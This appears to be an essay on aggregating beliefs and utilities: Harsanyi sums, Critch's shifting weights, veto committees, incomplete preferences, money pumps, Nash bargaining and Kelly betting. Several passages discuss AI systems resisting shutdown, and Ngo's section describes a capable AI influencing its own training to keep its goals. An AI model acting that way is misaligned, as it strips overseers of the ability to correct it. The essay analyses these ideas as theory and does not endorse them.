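Perhaps a group should sometimes ignore its members' unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) defend this view in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, a duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, so both would rather fight. If we average their beliefs, each has an even chance of winning, and if we average their utilities, either result is worth −2. A group with these averaged beliefs and utilities prefers no duel, which looks like the better judgement.

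Mongin calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*, because the members prefer the same act for reasons that contradict each other. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope that foreign goods and people will sweep away the old way of life. Others value the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect too little traffic to threaten it. Mongin argues that a preference counts for an outside observer only through the reasons behind it, and here the reasons contradict each other. He concludes that the unanimous vote is no argument for the bridge, though the bridge may still be a good idea.

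Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply Pareto indifference only to plans for which all the members agree on the probability of every outcome. They prove that the group meets this weaker condition if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probability distribution is a weighted sum of theirs. The result about probabilities is surprising, since the condition seems to be about tastes. The proof starts with an event to which every member gives a probability of 1/2. Each member is indifferent between getting a prize if the event happens and getting the same prize if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2. The theorem assumes that the members can divide events as finely as they like, which allows the result to be extended to all other events.

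The weaker condition does not apply to plans 1 and 2, because the partners disagree about how likely each plan is to produce stout. The brewery may therefore average their beliefs and tastes and choose plan 2. Whether this is acceptable seems to depend on who the group is for. A government that refuses to license a duel can argue that it is protecting the gentlemen's lives. But the brewery needs Alice and Bob to consent to its decisions, and they have an obvious reason to bypass a rule that picks a plan they both expect to be worse. The weaker condition also does not guarantee a compromise, because the weights need not be positive and one member can still have all the weight.

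One problem with averaging beliefs is that the average ignores what each person's belief reveals about what they have seen. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn where most of the balls are black and, say, 10% are white. Each sees only their own ball and estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball should answer 10%, since the other ball would have to be white as well. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%. But the two answers together show that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would work this out and both change their minds.

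Averaging beliefs with fixed weights also conflicts with learning. Suppose Alice and Bob both treat each day's weather as independent, so neither changes their forecast after a wet day, and their average for the next day stays at 0.55. The averaged distribution gives two rainy days in a row a probability of (0.8² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.365. After one rainy day, a group that updates that distribution by Bayes' rule should therefore forecast rain with probability 0.365/0.55 ≈ 0.66 rather than 0.55. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds that if a group must both update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility, then under mild Pareto and continuity conditions it must add utilities but combine beliefs by a logarithmic pool, a weighted product of the members' distributions.

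### Weights that follow the better forecaster

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley, considers two players who disagree about the world and build a machine to act for both of them. Each player knows what the other believes and no longer changes their mind because of it. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning a complete plan for what the machine will do after anything it might observe, which can't be changed to make one player better off without making the other worse off, as each player judges it.

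The frontier argument from the previous section still works if we calculate each player's expected utility with that player's own probabilities. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a sum $w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B]$ for some starting weights. The new step is to split each expectation according to the history $h$ of what the machine observes:

$$E_i[U_i] = \sum_h P_i(h)\, E_i[U_i \mid h]$$

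Once the machine has observed a particular $h$, its later actions can affect only the term for that history. It should therefore maximise the sum of $w_i P_i(h)\,E_i[U_i \mid h]$ over the members. Dividing by the total so that the weights add up to 1, we get

$$w_i(h) = \frac{w_i\,P_i(h)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(h)}$$

Each member's weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability that member gave to what happened. If the machine's actions influence what it observes, $P_i(h)$ is the probability of the observations given those actions. This has the form of Bayes' rule, but it updates the members' weights rather than the probabilities of hypotheses. If the members share the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights never change, which gives Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights again.

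Alice and Bob start with equal weights. After one rainy day, Alice's weight is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73. If both treat the days as independent, her weight after three rainy days is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.3³) = 0.512/0.539 ≈ 0.95. If the first day is dry instead, her weight falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.22.

After rain, the brewery would rate stout at 7.3, brown ale at 6 and lager at 2.7, so it would serve stout at the fair. After a dry morning, it would rate lager highest, at 7.8, and serve that. These two choices make up plan 1, from which Alice expects 8 and Bob expects 7. A brewery with fixed equal weights would serve brown ale in any weather, and both partners would expect only 6.

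The partners are in effect betting on the weather, with influence as the stake. Each expects to gain influence. By Alice's probabilities, her weight after the first day will average about 0.63, and by Bob's probabilities, so will his. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give an example in which all the gain comes from the bet. Two people are about to share a cake. One is 90% sure it is red, the other is 90% sure it is green, and neither cares about the colour. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them and a whole one 30, so an even split yields 20 each. If the whole cake goes to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch and Russell prove that an agent with fixed weights always leaves at least one of the two expecting less than 27.

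This is consistent with the impossibility theorems. Critch's machine respects unanimity, but it prefers stout in the rain and lager in the dry, and Mongin's theorems exclude tastes that depend on the weather. One can still describe the machine as an ordinary expected utility maximiser by imagining a hidden coin. If the coin landed heads, the world works as Alice thinks and her goals are the right ones, and if it landed tails, the same is true of Bob. The machine acts as though it were learning how the coin landed. Critch suggests that if a person were roughly such a mixture of outlooks, a shift in the weights might feel like answering a moral question by observing the world.

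In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) later built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behaviour in a simple environment. Their study illustrates how the rule works but leaves open whether members would accept such an agent.

### Whether the loser would pay

After three rainy days, Bob has 5% of the influence. He need not think he was wrong, because he gave three wet days in a row a probability of 0.027, which is unlikely but not impossible. He still gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3. In his view, the agreement now commits the brewery to serving Alice almost exclusively, just because he was unlucky. If he can leave and take half the equipment with him, he probably will. Critch and Russell say their result could help negotiations, provided that the parties stay willing to uphold the contract after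 its bets have been settled.

Ngo's objection to the coin toss applies here too, and it may be stronger. Bob loses influence day by day rather than in a single toss, so he can see it happening and act while he still has some. Under the formula, a member who gave zero probability to something that then happens loses all its weight and never regains any. If the partners hand everything to a jointly built successor, Bob can't withdraw and the problem goes away. But for subagents that keep some power of their own, such as the divisions of a firm or perhaps the drives of a person, Pareto optimality at the start doesn't guarantee that the arrangement will last.

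Critch lists several other gaps. The rule does not set the starting weights, and a policy that ignores one player entirely counts as Pareto optimal. Players may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, or misreport their beliefs. A player who knows that the other has seen relevant evidence should want to buy that evidence rather than bet against it, as the urn example would suggest. The assumption that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree is stronger than it may sound, because by a theorem of Robert Aumann's, which Mongin cites, this is possible only if they started from different probabilities.

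### Utility as a ratio of two measures

A commenter on Ngo's proposal suggested treating beliefs and values as the same kind of thing, so that one method could pool both. The suggestion uses the Jeffrey–Bolker version of expected utility, which builds on Jeffrey's idea of assigning probability and utility to the same propositions. It represents an agent by two measures over the same set of possibilities. One is the ordinary probability $P$. The other, which the commenter called "shouldness", is a measure $Q$ that gives each possibility its probability times its utility. The expected utility of any event $E$ is then the ratio

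$$U(E) = \frac{Q(E)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose Alice gives good, fair and poor sales probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives her $Q$ of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which also adds up to 1. The expected utility of sales not being poor is (0.6 + 0.3)/(0.5 + 0.3) = 1.125. Since $Q$ has the same form as a probability distribution, the group can pool its members' $Q$s the same way it pools their $P$s. The commenter thought that markets might pool both, as markets seem easier to set up for probabilities than for utilities.

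If the group takes plain averages of the two measures, the pooled utility of an event $E$ is $\sum_i P_i(E)\,U_i(E)$ divided by $\sum_i P_i(E)$. This is an average of the members' utilities, weighted by how probable each member thought the event was. Critch's weights are the same when members start out equal. Members are therefore making the same bet as in Critch's result, and one whose forecasts fail loses influence over the group's values as well as its beliefs.

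The old difficulties remain in a new form. For $Q$ to add up to 1, each member's utilities must be positive and average 1 under that member's own probabilities, and this scaling determines how members' utilities compare with one another without any justification for comparing them that way. Unanimity can also fail. Suppose Alice assigns utilities of 1.9 and 1.8 to two of the options, and Bob assigns them 0.2 and 0.1, so both prefer the first. If Alice thinks the group will choose the first with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.45, and Bob thinks the reverse, the pooled utilities are 0.37 for the first and 1.63 for the second. The group then prefers the second option because of how its members expected it to choose.

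The commenter conceded that the fundamental problems of aggregation seem unchanged, since different agents' priors are no easier to compare than their values. A market in shouldness would also have no definite outcome to settle its bets, the way rainfall settles a bet on rain. It could settle them only by what the coalition eventually decides it wants, which is the decision the market is supposed to help the coalition make.

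## Committees with no common utility function, and whether they last

Every rule for the brewery so far has given it a utility function, or at least a set of weights for its owners' utilities. A group can also manage without either. Suppose that Alice and Bob have a spare vat that holds one product at a time, and that the brewery changes the product only if neither partner vetoes the change. Their utilities are as follows:

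| Product in the vat | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Stout | 4 | 1 |
| Lager | 1 | 4 |
| Porter | 5 | 2 |

Each partner vetoes any change that would lower their own utility, so the brewery accepts only Pareto improvements. It will fill an empty vat with anything and replace stout with porter. It will never switch from stout or porter to lager, because Alice would object, or from lager to stout or porter, because Bob would.

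These preferences are incomplete because they leave lager unranked against both stout and porter. We can't fix this by calling unranked products equally good. Stout and porter would then both be as good as lager, and so as good as each other, yet both partners prefer porter. The brewery's final product also depends on the order of the offers. If someone offers it stout while the vat is empty and lager later, it will keep the stout, but if the lager comes first, it will keep the lager.

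This doesn't let anyone lead the brewery through a cycle of trades and collect a fee each time round. Every change the brewery accepts raises at least one partner's utility and lowers neither's, so the sum of their utilities rises with each change and no series of changes can return to its starting point.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto, could replace the single utility maximiser almost anywhere we would use one as a model. People often defend the single maximiser as a model of capable systems by arguing that any other system would waste resources, and that evolution or competition would weed it out. Wentworth replied that the waste comes from cycles in a system's preferences, and that a system can avoid cycles while leaving many pairs of options unranked. For any finite set of options and any preferences without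 cycles, there is a committee of this kind with exactly those preferences.

The vat needs a committee of two, but some preferences over $2n$ options need $n$ members. A commenter worried that since the world has exponentially many possible states, a committee that ranked them might need more members than there are atoms. Another replied that real preferences are far from random. People care about a small number of things, such as food and company, and one member for each might be enough.

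Wentworth used the same idea to explain preferences that depend on history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences are consistent if we count "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as separate options. She can never move from one to the other, so she needs no preference between them. Similarly, past trades in a market determine which traders are rich, and the rich traders' tastes influence what the market as a whole buys. The traders never vote to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another.

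Human choices also depend heavily on history, and Wentworth guessed that a committee of maximisers describes them better than a single maximiser does. Commenters pointed out that this account depends mostly on the veto. A mind whose strongest drive wins, or whose drives vote by majority, may have several parts without behaving like a veto committee, and a mind without parts may still behave like one. Wentworth replied with a conjecture that evolution should find committees more easily than other designs, because changing one member leaves a committee that still avoids cycles, while a random change to most other designs would introduce them.

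### Many utility functions instead of one

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that if we drop completeness but keep independence and a form of continuity, there is still a utility function that gives lottery $p$ a higher expected utility than lottery $q$ whenever the agent prefers $p$ to $q$. The converse fails, because $p$ can also have the higher expected utility when the agent has no preference between the two. For the brewery, the sum of the partners' utilities is such a function, and it gives porter 7 and lager 5 although the brewery has no preference between them. A single function therefore can't show which pairs the agent leaves unranked.

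A set of functions can. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity exactly when there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that

$$p \succsim q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad E_p[u] \ge E_q[u]\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } \mathcal{U}$$

Here $p \succsim q$ means that the agent finds $p$ at least as good as $q$. This is the veto committee again, with one member for each function, and it extends Wentworth's claim from certain outcomes to gambles. Such a committee gives up only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, completeness. It still satisfies independence, for example. If both partners prefer porter to stout, both also prefer a 10% chance of porter to a 10% chance of stout.

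The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so it doesn't help members who disagree about the facts. It also doesn't identify the members, because different committees can have the same preferences. Suppose a third partner joins whose utility is always the sum of Alice's and Bob's. She would never veto a change that they both accept, so the brewery's preferences would be the same with or without her.

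### Giving up a veto in advance

Wentworth later changed his mind after Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded him that the members of a veto committee would want to get rid of their vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, sets out the argument.

Suppose a customer is about to order either stout or lager from the brewery, with equal probability. A stout order would change Alice's and Bob's utilities by (+3, −1), and a lager order would change them by (−1, +3). If the partners keep their vetoes, one of them will reject whichever order comes, and neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept either order, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. The agreement is a Pareto improvement in expectation, even though neither order is a Pareto improvement by itself. With the agreement in place, the brewery acts as if it were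 maximising the sum of the partners' utilities, which either order raises by 2.

The partners can reach an agreement even if one type of order is more common. If 90% of orders are for stout, accepting everything gives Alice an average of 2.6 and Bob −0.6, so Bob would refuse to sign. But they could agree to accept all lager orders and to draw a random number at the signing, with a 1/9 chance of committing them to accept stout orders too. The brewery then takes a stout order with probability 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, the same as for lager, and each partner expects 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. This agreement also maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with Bob's counted three times. Accepting stout orders doesn't change that sum, so a random draw can decide whether to accept them.

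In Wentworth and Lorell's example, two friends, John and David, are choosing a pizza. John's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy, and David's are 1, 2 and 3. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If both give up these vetoes, the pair can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Their new ranking is pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, which is also the order of their total utilities (5, 4 and 3).

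The same trick works whenever a committee prefers B to A and leaves C unranked against both. The members allow some moves from A to C and some from C to B, and adjust the probabilities until C comes up as often as before. The only overall effect is that B sometimes replaces A. If the preferences contain no such trio, unranked options behave like ties, and one utility function describes all the preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximiser's preferences are safe from further contracts. They present this as a sketch, and it yields a ranking of outcomes rather than a full theory of gambles.

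It also depends on the members keeping their word. When a stout order arrives, Bob loses 1 by honouring the agreement and would rather veto. He might still honour it if he expects more orders. Suppose each order is equally likely to be stout or not, each has a chance $d$ of being followed by another, and one broken promise ends the agreement. Bob then expects $d/(1-d)$ further orders, each worth 1 to him on average, so he does better to keep his promise if $d$ is above 1/2. If $d$ is lower, he needs a court or some other way to bind himself.

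Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several weaknesses. One is that the committee members are oddly short-sighted. They think ahead when they sign the contract but judge each trade only by its immediate result. A member who always thought ahead might accept a mushroom pizza because a vegetarian will soon offer a sausage pizza for it. The value of each pizza would then change with time and new information, and the contract would have to be a policy that allows for this.

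They also assume the members agree about which offers to expect. If Alice thinks 90% of orders will be for lager and Bob thinks 90% will be for stout, each expects to lose 0.6 by accepting everything, and no choice of probabilities will suit them both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help. For example, Alice could pay Bob something worth 1 to each of them if a stout order comes, and he could pay her the same if a lager order comes. A stout order would then be worth (2, 0) and a lager order (0, 2). But with such payments, the partners don't need an agreement in advance, because even a veto committee would accept either order.

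If the argument is right, economists who deny that a market has a single utility function should be able to make a lot of money by designing contracts that complete the market's preferences and charging the traders a share of the gains. This is a fair challenge, but writing and enforcing the contracts might cost more than the traders would gain.

### Whether any theorem forces completeness

A few months earlier, the philosopher Elliott Thornley had attacked the idea behind such arguments in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI risk had often claimed that certain "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that can't be described as an expected utility maximiser is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley went through the theorems these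 writers cited and found that none of them proves the claim.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect a set of axioms with a utility function, and don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money, but they put no limits on what that person wants. The complete class theorem, from statistics, concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Some commenters objected that all of these are coherence theorems in a looser sense. Thornley replied that theorems in the looser sense don't support the conclusion that people had drawn from them.

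His interest was partly practical. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences, so that they are useful but still let people shut them down. That won't work if every capable agent eventually fills in its missing preferences.

Thornley distinguishes a gap in someone's preferences from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of \$10 will choose whichever pot we add a dollar to. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out in *Small amendment arguments* exactly when this test reveals a gap, and find that it need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice.

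The remaining argument is the money pump, the argument that an agent with some defect in its preferences can end up paying for what it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022) defends each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms this way. The vat example illustrates the pump against incompleteness. The brewery prefers porter to stout but doesn't rank lager against either. It has porter and can swap it for lager, then swap the lager for stout. If it is willing to swap any unranked pair, it may make both swaps and end up with stout.

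The veto committee is safe from this pump because Alice blocks the first swap. But if the brewery starts with stout and can swap it for lager, then the lager for porter, Alice again blocks the first swap. The brewery keeps its stout when it could have had porter, which both partners prefer. Thornley and Wentworth, in later work, therefore agree that the 2019 committee follows a bad rule, but they disagree about whether it needs a complete ranking or only a better rule.

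Thornley's rule is that an agent should never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up porter for lager, it keeps the lager when offered stout. This never requires the agent to act against its preferences, because it had none between lager and stout. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) generalises the rule. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another plan it could have followed, and picks freely among the rest. An agent that starts with stout discards the plan of keeping it, because the plan that leads to porter is better. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and knows what choices it will face avoids every sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results.

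Gustafsson objects that once the agent holds lager, porter is no longer available, so its earlier chance at porter gives it no reason to refuse stout. His argument depends on *decision-tree separability*, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley answers that even if the principle is a rule of rationality, we need a reason to expect advanced agents to follow it, and an agent that ignores it escapes the pump. This seems a good answer as far as prediction goes, because an agent has an obvious incentive to remember what it gave up.

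### What a planner with gaps would do

Petersen's rule can also handle the customer's order, with even odds. The brewery has four plans, with these expected changes in utility:

| Plan | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both kinds of order | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only stout orders | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only lager orders | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both | 1 | 1 |

An agent with a gap between Alice's values and Bob's will rule out refusing both, since accepting both is better by either set of values. It can reach the result Wentworth and Lorell wanted without signing anything or completing its preferences. But it may also choose to accept only stout orders, which Bob would never agree to if he were a real partner with a veto. So it matters whether the committee has actual members, who have something to bargain from, or is just a way to describe an agent's preferences.

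Each of the three remaining plans also maximises some weighted sum, as expected from the earlier argument about the Pareto frontier. Accepting both kinds of order is best if Alice's weight is between 1/4 and 3/4, and accepting only one kind is best outside that range. A planner with gaps therefore looks to an observer like an expected utility maximiser whose weights nobody knew in advance.

It might still use different weights on different days. Suppose the brewery chooses between porter and lager on Monday, and again on Tuesday, when the lager is slightly better at (1.1, 4.1). Adding up the two days gives these totals:

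| Monday | Tuesday | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | Porter | 10 | 4 |
| Porter | Lager | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Lager | Porter | 6 | 6 |
| Lager | Lager | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Lager on Monday followed by porter on Tuesday is worse for both partners than porter followed by lager. An agent that foresees both choices will avoid the worse sequence, and each of the other three sequences is consistent with some fixed weights. If Tuesday's choice comes as a surprise, an agent that happened to pick lager on Monday may then pick porter. Petersen's rule for surprises allows this, because the agent disregards options it can no longer reach. An agent with fixed weights would avoid the bad sequence even without foresight. An agent with preference gaps could avoid it by remembering Monday's choice and refusing porter, but it would then be acting on the weights that its first choice happened to reveal.

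An agent that avoids losses may gradually come to behave as though its preferences were complete, a worry Petersen calls *trammelling*. For choices the agent foresees, the reply is that a plan chosen freely remains a free choice. If a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. Wentworth answered in a comment that the rule just moves all the trammelling to the start. After choosing its plan, the agent acts as though its preferences were complete, and for purposes such as shutting down an AI system, what matters is how it acts.

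Petersen proves a limit for the case of surprises. Suppose the options fall into classes, with every pair ranked inside a class and no pair ranked across classes. The agent will then always be free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. The condition on classes is hard to meet. If stout and lager are not ranked against each other but an empty vat is worse than both, the options cannot be divided into such classes.

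One more assumption concerns gambles. Suppose John and David toss a coin. On heads they start with a mushroom pizza and are offered a swap for anchovy, and on tails they start with anchovy and are offered a swap for pepperoni. With vetoes they end up with mushroom on heads and anchovy on tails. With the contract they end up with anchovy on heads and pepperoni on tails. On either result, the contract gives them a pizza that is unranked against the one they would get with vetoes. Before the toss, though, their chance of anchovy is one half either way, and the contract replaces a one-half chance of mushroom with a one-half chance of pepperoni.

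Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational agent must prefer the second gamble in cases like this. On the rival view, the agent need not, since the first gamble is guaranteed not to produce an outcome the agent likes less. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, the pizza contract is an improvement even for an agent with no members to sign it. Counting the brewery's orders as an improvement requires a stronger assumption, because neither (+3, −1) nor (−1, +3) ranks above no change. The gain appears only when we average each partner's utility, which the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok allows.

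So an agent does not have to complete its preferences. But its members have good reason to give up their vetoes if they foresee the offers, agree on the probabilities, and can make binding commitments.

### Why goals might resist simplification

An agreement to give up vetoes does not change the members' goals. Alice and Bob's brewery may come to maximise one sum, but that sum contains everything either of them cares about. Separately, an agent's goals might become simpler, so that it begins with many concerns and ends up pursuing one. Ngo had argued that more intelligent AIs would tend to systematise their goals in this way, until they maximised some simple quantity that people would find worthless. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he gave a reason they might not.

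The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal, because an agent that stops wanting something will probably stop bringing it about. Ngo applied this to the goals within a single agent. If each goal behaves like a subagent that looks after its own interests, the existing goals will resist a simplification that would remove them.

An agent's goals can't stay entirely fixed, because its concepts change as it learns. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul to heaven. If he comes to believe that neither souls nor heaven exist, he can keep the goal only by asking what he would do if they did. He would do better to drop it or turn it into something related, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. Ngo therefore expects an agent's goals to develop through bargaining between a wish to systematise and the particular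 goals it would systematise.

This picture rests on three assumptions, and Ngo grants that none of them is obvious. The first is that subagents understand their situation well enough to defend themselves, which he finds plausible for something like a whole worldview but less so for smaller parts. The second is that bargaining affects how the goals change. A neural network's training might overwrite its goals regardless, but a capable system might influence its own training, for example by selecting the data. The third is that outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, though they may strengthen some goals' bargaining positions and affect how easily goals can make binding agreements.

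Binding agreements are probably the hardest part. A later self may find an earlier self's promise burdensome and badly mistaken, and the earlier self may have been too ignorant to predict whether the later one would keep it. Ngo suggests that symmetry could help, because if I break my past self's commitments, I have less reason to trust my future self to keep mine. Ainslie's account of willpower is similar, in that one lapse leads a person to expect others. If such agreements hold, a goal can keep the influence it secured early even after other goals become much cleverer, as Ngo says his childhood goals still do. A single simple maximiser is then the limiting case in which the wish to systematise has overwhelming bargaining power.

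Robin Hanson has described how organisations rot as their divisions lose clear boundaries and interfere in one another's work. Ngo admits that coalitions invite this by letting many subagents weigh in on each decision. Someone could reorganise the coalition from above, but its members would have little reason to trust the reorganiser. One commenter on the essay speculated that consultation could sometimes reduce the damage, because subagents with no say may look for ways around the boundaries.

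### Pressure from simpler rivals

Competition may push an agent to simplify its goals even if those goals resist simplification. Dai worried that mergers would force complicated agents to simplify their goals to keep up with simpler ones.

Ngo at first doubted that the simpler agents would be competitive, since AI systems with goals written out in symbols have done badly against neural networks. He then thought of a case where they might be. If a small council decided how the world handles advanced AI, a dictator could bring his country into the coalition in exchange for a seat. A democracy would find this harder, because its citizens might not want their current leader to have that much power. The dictatorship's advantage is that everyone can see what will satisfy it.

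If this legibility is what matters most, a complicated agent might need better ways to show others what it wants more than it needs simpler goals. It could also ask for something simple that stands in for its full goals. For example, another participant in the exchange proposed that people could ask to be kept alive and to get their resources back later. That request is easy to state, even though what they would do with the resources is hard to describe.

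Ngo also argued that the universe is very large, which leaves a lot of room for trade. How much this helps depends on how quickly additional resources become less valuable to an agent. An agent whose utility is the square root of its resources keeps 99.5% of its utility after giving away 1% of them. An agent whose utility is linear in its resources loses 1%, however large the universe is. The same participant said that he finds the argument unpersuasive because he gives most weight to linear returns. But losing 1% might still be better than fighting a war.

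Ngo's last answer was a "generational contract", in which powerful agents spend some of their resources on the values of their weaker predecessors. Without it, each generation has a reason to suppress the next before it can take over, and the conflict could be very destructive. Even an agent with simple goals might honour the contract, since it may have successors of its own. A generation that was sure it would be the last would not have that reason, and if earlier generations could foresee this, they would have less reason to honour the contract too.

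## Fair shares and the independence axiom

A merged agent that adds up Alice's and Bob's utilities can't value an even division of the cake for its own sake. In a series of essays from late 2022, Scott Garrabrant argued that a group should multiply its members' utilities instead. He calls the approach *geometric rationality*.

To get an ordinary expectation, we add up values weighted by their probabilities. To get the *geometric expectation* of a quantity $X$, we raise each possible value to the power of its probability and multiply the results:

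$$G[X] = \prod_x x^{\,p(x)} = \exp\big(E[\log X]\big)$$

The two forms are equal because logarithms turn products into sums. If $X$ is equally likely to be 1 or 9, its ordinary expectation is 5 and its geometric expectation is $\sqrt{1 \times 9} = 3$. If $X$ has any chance of being 0, its geometric expectation is 0, however large its other values are.

For a group, the members' weights $w_i$, which add up to 1, take the place of the probabilities, and the members' expected utilities take the place of the values. The group then ranks a lottery $L$ by

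$$V(L) = \prod_i \big(E_L[u_i]\big)^{w_i}$$

where no utility may be negative. Garrabrant interprets a member's weight as the chance of being that member, for someone who doesn't know which member she is. With equal weights and linear utilities, giving Alice a share $a$ of the cake has a value of $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. This is largest when $a(1-a)$ is largest, and since the slope of $a(1-a)$ is $1 - 2a$, that happens at $a = 1/2$. Each partner gets half, and the group strictly prefers this to any other division.

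### Nash's bargain

John Nash had arrived at the same product in 1950 by asking what two bargainers should agree on. Each has a fallback, which is what they get if there is no deal. Nash proved that maximising the product of the bargainers' gains over their fallbacks is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the deal is Pareto optimal, it treats bargainers in identical positions identically, it doesn't depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility scale, and it doesn't change if we remove options the bargainers would not have chosen. Garrabrant's formula is Nash's rule with the fallbacks set to zero and unequal weights allowed.

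The third condition fixes a problem with the sum. Doubling all of Alice's utilities doubles the product for every division, so the ranking stays the same. Alice therefore gains nothing by claiming that cake matters twice as much to her, a lie that got her 80% of the cake when the agent added square-root utilities. Her other lie still works. If she claims that any share below 80% is worthless and that 80% is as good as the whole cake, the best plan for the group is to give her 80% with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise give Bob everything.

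The product is closer to Harsanyi's weighted sum than it looks. A small change in the members' utilities changes the logarithm of the product by

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{u_i}\,\Delta u_i$$

so near any given point the group behaves as though it were adding up utilities, with a weight of $w_i/u_i$ on each member. The worse a member is doing, the more that member's gains count. This is why the product stops short of giving one partner the whole cake.

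Suppose Alice and Bob do accept a common scale, on which a whole cake is worth 3 to her and 1 to him. Maximising the sum gives Alice the whole cake, for a total of 3. Equalising their utilities gives her a quarter of it, for 0.75 each and a total of 1.5. Nash's rule, which maximises the product, gives each of them half, so Alice has 1.5 and Bob 0.5, for a total of 2. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim that Nash's rule is a compromise between maximising the sum and equalising utilities, and leans towards the sum.

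### Betting on behalf of several selves

Gamblers know the geometric expectation from a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, which is to bet so as to maximise the geometric expectation of wealth. Suppose Alice has \$100, gives rain a probability of 0.8 each day, and can bet on each day's weather at even odds. If she stakes a fraction $f$ of her money on rain, the geometric expectation of her wealth is proportional to $(1+f)^{0.8}(1-f)^{0.2}$, which is largest at $f = 0.6$. Under Kelly's rule she stakes \$60 on the first day and ends it with \$160 or \$40. Someone who maximised expected wealth would stake everything every day and, by Alice's own probabilities, would have an 89% chance of being broke after ten days. A Kelly bettor's money would typically grow by about 21% a day.

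Garrabrant derives Kelly's rule from Nash's by treating the Alice who will see rain and the Alice who will see a dry day as two bargainers, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Each wants as much money as possible, and neither can give any to the other. In effect, the first owns \$80 and bets it on rain, while the second owns \$20 and bets it on a dry day. The two bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of \$60 on rain.

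The rule also gives the same net bet whether we treat a group as one agent or as several. Bob has \$100 too and gives rain a probability of 0.3, so he stakes \$40 on a dry day. Together the partners have a net stake of \$20 on rain, the same as a single Kelly bettor with \$200 and their average forecast of 0.55. If it rains, Alice has \$160 of their \$220, or 73%, which is also her weight under Critch's formula after one rainy day.

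Kelly betting breaks none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because maximising the geometric expectation of wealth is the same as maximising the ordinary expectation of its logarithm, and the logarithm of wealth is a valid utility function. A group can violate the independence axiom when it takes ordinary expectations for each member and then multiplies them together.

### Preferring the coin

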